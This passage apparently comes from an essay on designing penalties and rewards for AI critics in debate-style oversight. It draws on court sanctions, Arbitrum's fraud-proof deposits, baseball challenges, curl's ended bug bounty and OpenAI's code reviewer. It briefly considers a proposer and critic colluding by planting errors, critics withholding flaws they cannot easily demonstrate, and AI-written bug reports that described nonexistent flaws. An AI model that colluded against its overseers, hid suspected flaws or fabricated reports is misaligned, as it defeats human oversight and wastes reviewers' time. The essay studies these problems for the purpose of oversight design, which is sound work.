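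Three quarters of the judges surveyed also said that groundless litigation was a small problem or no problem in their courts. Most considered prompt rulings on requests to dismiss a case among the most effective ways to deal with it, and they ranked Rule 11 lower. A designer might likewise get more from a judge that rejects baseless objections quickly than from a larger penalty.

The penalty also created new disputes. In five courts with about 55,000 cases, 980 cases involved a request for sanctions or a judge's own move to impose them, and judges wrote 456 opinions on these issues. In the survey, 38 percent of judges said at least half of the requests for sanctions were themselves groundless. Half of the judges said the rule made lawyers more hostile to each other. The Federal Judicial Center's *FJC Directions* reports that 20 percent thought the rule hindered settlement in more cases than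 not, while 11 percent thought it helped.

If a proposer could ask the judge to penalize unfounded objections, it would likewise have a reason to ask after every objection, so the designer would also need to penalize groundless requests.

### Twenty-one days to withdraw

A 1993 revision made sanctions discretionary and added a withdrawal period, often called a safe harbor. A party that wants sanctions must first send its request to the opponent, who has 21 days to withdraw or correct the disputed filing before the request can be filed in court. The revision also lets a lawyer label a factual claim as likely to have evidence after further investigation.

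Some lawmakers thought these changes made the rule too weak. In 2004, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made sanctions mandatory again, abolished the withdrawal period and required violators to pay the other side's resulting legal fees (Trial Ad Notes, *District judges surveyed re Rule 11*, 2005). The bill did not become law.

A withdrawal period lets a critic raise an objection it is unsure of and decide whether to stand by it after hearing the reply. Without this period, a critic that is 60 percent sure of a flaw normally stays silent if the reward is 1, the penalty is 3 and the judge never errs.

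Now suppose the critic can withdraw an objection without penalty after the proposer replies. The reply convinces the critic to withdraw 80 percent of the time if the work is correct, and never if the flaw is real. Objecting now has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.36, so the critic objects. The chance of a flaw above which the critic gains on average by objecting falls from 75 percent to 37.5 percent.

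The penalty still discourages critics from insisting on weak objections. A critic that is initially 37.5 percent sure of an objection becomes 75 percent sure after an unconvincing reply, which makes it just confident enough to continue. The 75 percent threshold therefore applies only after the critic has heard the other side. The judge also saves time because it doesn't have to rule on withdrawn objections.

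If withdrawing is free, a critic could raise many baseless objections and withdraw each one after the proposer has spent time answering it. A small charge for withdrawing would discourage this. A charge of 0.1 raises the break-even chance in the example only from 37.5 to about 40 percent, but a critic that knows the work is correct loses 0.1 each time it raises an objection and withdraws it. The judge should not see withdrawn objections, because they could damage the proposer's case without the critic having to defend them.

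### Suits without hard evidence

A withdrawal period doesn't help people who need evidence that only the other side has. Investors who sue a company for fraud are often in this position. In the early 1990s, companies complained that lawyers sued whenever a share price fell, hoping for a settlement. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. It requires investors to state specific facts at the start that strongly suggest deliberate or reckless fraud, and it generally stops them from demanding the company's documents until a judge decides the suit can proceed. It also requires judges to review these cases for violations of Rule 11.

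Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson (2007), in *Do the Merits Matter More?*, concluded that the Act had helped discourage frivolous suits. Before the Act, the outcomes of suits did not correlate with the accounting measures they studied, but afterward the two were correlated. Allegations of insider trading also began to match insiders' actual share sales.

The same pattern could appear if the Act had discouraged sound suits that lacked obvious evidence. Suppose that 100 suits include 30 baseless ones, 30 sound ones with obvious evidence and 40 sound ones without it. If a new rule deters only half of the last group, the share of suits with obvious evidence rises from 30 to 37.5 percent, even though all the baseless suits remain.

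Choi, Nelson and Pritchard (2009), in *The Screening Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act*, tested these two explanations by estimating whether investors would still have filed pre-Act suits once the Act was in force. They found no evidence that the Act would have made suits that settled for nuisance value less likely. In a 2007 version of the paper, they found that the Act discouraged suits that lacked hard evidence of fraud but would previously have won more than a nuisance settlement. The effect was stronger when there was also no sign of unusual insider trading. Suits with either kind of evidence were no less likely than before. They concluded that Congress had in effect changed the definition of merit.

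This is good evidence that the Act did more than remove nuisance suits, but it doesn't prove that the missing suits were sound. Settlement size is an imperfect measure of merit, because a company may pay a large sum to end a baseless suit that could ruin it, and investors with a sound claim may accept a small sum.

An AI critic faces similar pressure if it loses reward for every objection it can't support with easily checked evidence, such as an input that makes a program fail. It may stop reporting flaws that it has good reason to suspect but can't demonstrate. Dropping these objections would raise the share backed by checkable evidence, just as dropping baseless ones would, so a designer can't tell from a higher share which kind the critic dropped. Tests that use planted flaws should therefore include some that are hard to demonstrate, to see whether the critic still reports them.

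## Deposits, limited challenges and lost standing in working systems

Courts rely on human judgment, so researchers can rarely tell how many failed claims were unfounded. Some other systems reveal who was right more quickly or more precisely, and they discourage bad challenges in different ways.

| System | What a bad challenge costs | How the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, a blockchain network | A deposit worth millions of dollars | A program repeats the disputed step |
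| Major League Baseball | One of a team's two challenges | Cameras measure the pitch |
| Security reports to the curl project | A ban or public ridicule, until the project ended rewards altogether | A maintainer studies the report |
| OpenAI's code reviewer | Nothing directly, but OpenAI tunes it to hold back weak objections | Programmers' opinions and later changes to the code |

### Narrowing a dispute to one instruction

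Calculations on the Ethereum blockchain are expensive because many computers repeat each one. Arbitrum One therefore processes transactions on its own network and posts the result to Ethereum about once an hour. Ethereum accepts the result if nobody disputes it within 6.4 days. A false result could let a thief withdraw other people's money.

A protocol called BoLD has settled disputes over these results since February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). An objector posts a rival result, and both sides commit in advance to the state of the network after every block of transactions. Suppose they agree on the state before block 1 and disagree about the state after block 8. They compare their states after block 4. If these match, the first disagreement is in blocks 5 to 8; otherwise, it is in blocks 1 to 4. Two more comparisons identify a single block.

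Arbitrum's *BoLD* describes how the protocol narrows a dispute by repeated halving. The protocol first searches up to 2²⁶ blocks (about 67 million) for the disputed block, then up to 2¹⁹ large steps within that block, then the 2²³ single instructions within the disputed step. After at most 26 + 19 + 23 = 68 halvings, one instruction remains, and a program on Ethereum runs it to see which side is right.

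Irving and colleagues proposed the same kind of narrowing for long proofs. In these working systems, the obfuscated arguments problem doesn't arise because anyone can rerun the calculation, so an honest objector always knows which half contains the error.

In an early design of this kind, a cheat could post the correct result and then defend it badly on purpose (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024, *Dave*). The advance commitment also prevents this, because a player who has committed to every intermediate state can't misstate one later.

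Unless the program has a bug, the judge makes no mistakes, so false objections always lose and true ones win if the objector completes the dispute. A penalty of almost any size can therefore work. The practical limit on the deposit is how much money honest people can raise.

### Who gets the loser's deposit

Arbitrum refunds the winners' deposits and sends the losers' deposits to the treasury of the organization that governs the network. Under its published plan, 1 percent of the forfeited money goes to people who put up deposits to defend the correct result during the dispute. Arbitrum also plans to refund their transaction fees.

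Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains why the winner should not receive the whole deposit, even though a larger reward might encourage objections. An attacker could post a false result, put up the deposit for the correct side under another name, and get the money back by winning. With a 1 percent bounty, the attacker would lose at least 99 percent of the deposit. Arbitrum also wants to avoid a race in which honest objectors waste effort trying to be first.

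Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, analyze both problems. Suppose 50 people each spend 3 to find the same fraud, and a reward of 100 goes to one of them at random. Each receives 2 on average, for an average loss of 1. If they instead bid for the reward, the bids use it up, and even the winner doesn't recover the cost of finding the fraud.

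Dividing the reward among all successful objectors removes the race, but the total must still be large enough to cover everyone's costs and small enough that a cheat suffers a real loss even when allies collect part of it. If allies make up 40 percent of the objectors and the whole deposit goes to objectors, the cheat and the allies together lose 60 percent of it. If half of the deposit is destroyed, they lose 80 percent.

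A constant-sum reward in AI debate works only while the proposer and critic have opposed interests. If they learned to cooperate, the proposer could plant an error for the critic to catch, and their combined reward would stay the same. A designer could make planted errors reduce that combined reward by giving the critic less than the proposer loses.

### How large the deposit is and whom it shuts out

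To post a result, a participant must deposit 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency. An objector must deposit the same amount to back the rival result, then 555 ether to dispute large steps and 79 to dispute single instructions. Different people can supply these deposits. The system requires them from everyone, whereas a tribunal orders a deposit only for claims that a judge finds weak.

Arbitrum based its largest deposit, 3,600 ether, on the harm a baseless dispute can do. A dispute can delay all withdrawals by about a week. In October 2024, the network held about $3.4 billion that people might want to withdraw. If they could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere, a week's delay would have cost them about $3.3 million. The deposit was worth about $9.2 million at the exchange rate Arbitrum was using, nearly three times that.

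That margin depends on how much money is in the network. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* puts the amount at about $10 billion. With that figure, the same calculation gives $9.6 million for a week's delay, slightly more than the deposit was worth in 2024. A fixed penalty for an AI critic can likewise become too small if the system later handles more important work.

Deposits also get smaller at each level down because an attacker who makes many false claims at one level can force honest participants to make as many deposits at the next. Arbitrum made each deposit six or seven times smaller than the one above it. It estimates that an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. Raising this ratio to 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ether to open a dispute.

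Few people can afford even the current required deposit, which Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) value at about $9.8 million in *One Node, Two Roles*. At 5 percent interest, tying up that much money costs about $490,000 a year, or $56 an hour. The researchers work for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, and they describe the role as unsuitable for most parties.

Arbitrum lets people pool their money if they can't afford a deposit alone. Anyone can set up a pool for a result they believe is correct, and others can check the result before contributing. Checking requires no deposit, so someone who can't afford to object can still warn people who can. Pooling is a reasonable solution if enough money arrives within 6.4 days.

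The deposit may be impractical for a smaller network. Arbitrum Nova held only about $46 million, and a deposit of 3,600 ether would have been around a fifth of that. A smaller deposit would have made it cheap to delay withdrawals, so Arbitrum recommended keeping a list of approved participants instead.

Nehab and colleagues, who work on a rival system at Cartesi, argue that BoLD's deposits exclude independent participants and that an attacker with 6.5 times as much money as the defenders could still exhaust their funds. Cartesi's design requires only small deposits, but it eliminates false claims over several rounds, so a dispute takes two to five periods of about a week each, whereas BoLD needs only one extra period. Cartesi's *Bonds* adds that the deposits can help repay honest participants' expenses.

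### Paying people to check correct work

Deposits discourage false results, but don't pay anyone to look for errors. Anchuri and colleagues point out that checkers earn nothing as long as every result is correct. This gives them the same reason to stop checking that inspectors have in the inspection game. One remedy is to pay people for proof that they have rerun the calculation.

One person can register under several names and submit several proofs from a single run. Suppose a run costs $1.00 an hour, each registered name costs another $0.91, and all names share a fixed hourly payment equally. To support three independent checkers, the payment must be at least 3 × $1.91 = $5.73. If one checker registers a second name, they hold two of the four names and receive about $2.87, for costs of $2.82. The second name is profitable, so the payment encourages checkers to register more names instead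 of attracting new checkers.

Anchuri and colleagues estimated these costs for Arbitrum One. Under their estimates, a fixed payment can support only two independent checkers with one name each. Their model can support 30 if the total payment falls once the number of names passes a target.

A designer who pays critics to read work even when they find nothing wrong faces a similar problem if the critics are copies of one AI model, because they may all overlook the same flaws.

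### Two challenges a game

In baseball, a pitch the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if it passes through a zone over home plate and a ball if it misses. The umpire judges this by eye. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge the call. Cameras track the pitch, and their result replaces the umpire's call if the two differ.

Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. After two failures it can't challenge again, except that it gets a challenge in each extra inning, as Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* explains. (ABS stands for Automated Ball-Strike.)

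Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, and 54 percent succeeded, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers succeeded 59 percent of the time, batters 49 percent and pitchers 40 percent. In a 2025 trial in the top minor league, batters also succeeded less often than fielders, at 45 percent compared with nearly 55 percent, according to *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026).

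A team that fails a challenge loses a chance to correct a later call. Let g be the gain from overturning the current call and V the expected value of saving the challenge. Challenging is worthwhile if the chance of success is above V/(g + V). This is the break-even rule with reward g and penalty V.

Suppose a team has one challenge left and expects a 60 percent chance of winning a later challenge worth 1 run. Saving the challenge is worth 0.6 runs. If the current call is worth only 0.2 runs, the player should challenge only if more than 75 percent sure (0.6/0.8). If the current call is worth 1 run, the threshold falls to about 38 percent (0.6/1.6). Near the end of a game, the value of saving the challenge falls toward zero, so almost any challenge is worth trying.

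This predicts that challenges will succeed less often when more is at stake, because players will accept worse odds. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers part of the season, gives some support. Players won 46.5 percent of challenges in the most important situations and 41.3 percent with runners on all three bases, compared with 55.1 percent with no runners. However, the rates did not fall steadily as the stakes rose, and the lower rates could also be due to excitement making players less accurate.

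The playoffs fit the prediction less well. Teams challenged more often than in the regular season, as expected when games matter more, but batters also succeeded more often, according to the Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). Batters had a season of practice by then, and only the better teams make the playoffs.

Success rate is not the best measure of how well someone uses challenges. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81 percent of his, the highest rate among catchers who made at least 75, but he wasn't among the top six catchers in estimated runs prevented. Milwaukee's William Contreras led all catchers on that measure with 5.2, though he won only 57 percent of his 185 challenges.

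Teams may also save too many challenges. The season's 4,871 failed challenges average about two a game, while the two teams could lose four between them before extra innings. Some games probably had few doubtful calls, but in others players may have saved challenges they never used.

The cameras make this system unusually fair to a challenger who is right. A judge that makes mistakes would use up an honest critic's allowance by rejecting some valid objections. Suppose a critic can keep objecting until two of its objections fail. If it objects only to real flaws and the judge upholds 80 percent of its objections, it will win eight on average before it has to stop. In work with 20 real flaws, it would probably leave many unreported. A critic that invents flaws and wins 30 percent of the time would win fewer than one on average, so the limit still restricts the dishonest critic more.

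The allowance would also have to cover a batch of answers, and training would have to reward the critic for the whole batch for it to learn when to save a challenge. If training rewards the critic separately for each answer, as in the debates of Kenton and colleagues, using up a challenge on one answer has no effect on the critic's reward for the next.

### Bug reports that cost almost nothing to write

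A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a security flaw in software. The curl project, which makes a widely used free tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after AI-written reports overwhelmed the people who had to check them. Fewer than one report in twenty was sound, according to the summary of a talk by curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. The bad reports described flaws that didn't exist and sometimes named functions that weren't in curl's code.

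The break-even rule explains why AI had this effect. Suppose a sound report earns $1,000. A report that takes a day's work, worth $300, is worth submitting only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. If a chatbot cuts the cost of writing it to $5, that threshold falls to 0.5 percent. If only one report in twenty is sound and each takes an hour to check, reviewers spend 20 hours for every real flaw they find.

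Stenberg first tried to deter people from filing bad reports. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he added a form that asked people whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Bans didn't work well because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

Losing a reputation penalizes only people who have one. A ban would hurt someone with years of good reports but barely affect someone with a day-old account. A deposit would also penalize new accounts, but it would discourage volunteers from reporting real flaws they had found.

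Ending the rewards removed the financial motive without requiring the project to identify bad reporters. It also ended payment for sound reports, including some from people who used AI well. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. A rule against all AI-written reports would have excluded those too.

A limited search found no comparable figure for the share of sound reports after the rewards ended, so it is unclear how well the decision worked. Even if the share rose, people may also have stopped reporting some real flaws.

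Judging a security report is harder than reviewing a baseball call. A maintainer can quickly confirm that a function doesn't exist, but may need hours to decide whether an attacker could exploit a complicated weakness. Rejecting a report also doesn't prove that the code is safe.

An AI critic can't escape a bad record by opening a new account, because the designer controls its identity. A judge could therefore give less time to critics whose earlier objections failed. But the judge might then ignore a serious flaw found by a critic with a poor record. This would happen most often to critics that look for flaws the judge has trouble understanding. A designer could limit the damage by having the judge examine a random sample of the objections it would otherwise skip.

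### Holding back weak objections

OpenAI's code reviewer reads proposed changes to programs and comments on possible faults. The cost formula of Trębacz and colleagues shows when a comment is worth making. Let B be the benefit of fixing a real fault, V the cost of checking the comment and F the additional harm of a false alarm. The comment has positive value when its chance of being correct is above

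(V + F) / (B + F)

Suppose V is 5 and F is 10. If fixing the fault is worth 50, the threshold is 15/60, or 25 percent. For a security hole worth 1,000, the threshold is about 1.5 percent. For a spelling mistake worth 3, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so the reviewer should never mention it. A single threshold for all comments would therefore either block reports of possible security holes or let through too many trivial complaints.

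Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for sounder comments. They plot the trade-off and describe the loss as modest. Users can adjust the balance with written instructions that ask for only the most critical and certain faults or for as many findings as possible.

Some improvements reduced false alarms without this loss. A model caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. More computing time also reduced false alarms. A critic that can better check its suspicions has less need to choose between staying silent and guessing.

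In use at OpenAI, 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments led the author to change the code. For changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 46 percent. More than 80 percent of users' reactions to the comments were positive.

These figures are only a rough guide to how many comments were correct. An author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a real fault because of a deadline. People who react to a comment may also differ from those who don't. OpenAI also had people rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Those ratings are more direct evidence, but the raters could still misunderstand unfamiliar code.

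Missed bugs are even harder to count. One of OpenAI's tests used bugs that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The test can't show how many other bugs the reviewer being tested missed, and it gives no credit for correct new findings. The measured loss could therefore be small even if that reviewer often doesn't report unusual bugs.

A review with no comments can also mislead programmers. Trębacz and colleagues worry that programmers will treat it as a guarantee that the code is safe. This risk probably grows as the comments become more accurate, because programmers have more reason to trust the reviewer.

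A designer can estimate the loss by recording the comments that the reviewer holds back and having experts check a random sample for real faults. If the reviewer holds back 1,000 comments and 8 of the 100 checked are correct, the full record contains about 80 real faults. The designer could then lower the threshold if fixing those faults was worth the extra false alarms. The sample would still miss any fault that the reviewer never suspected.
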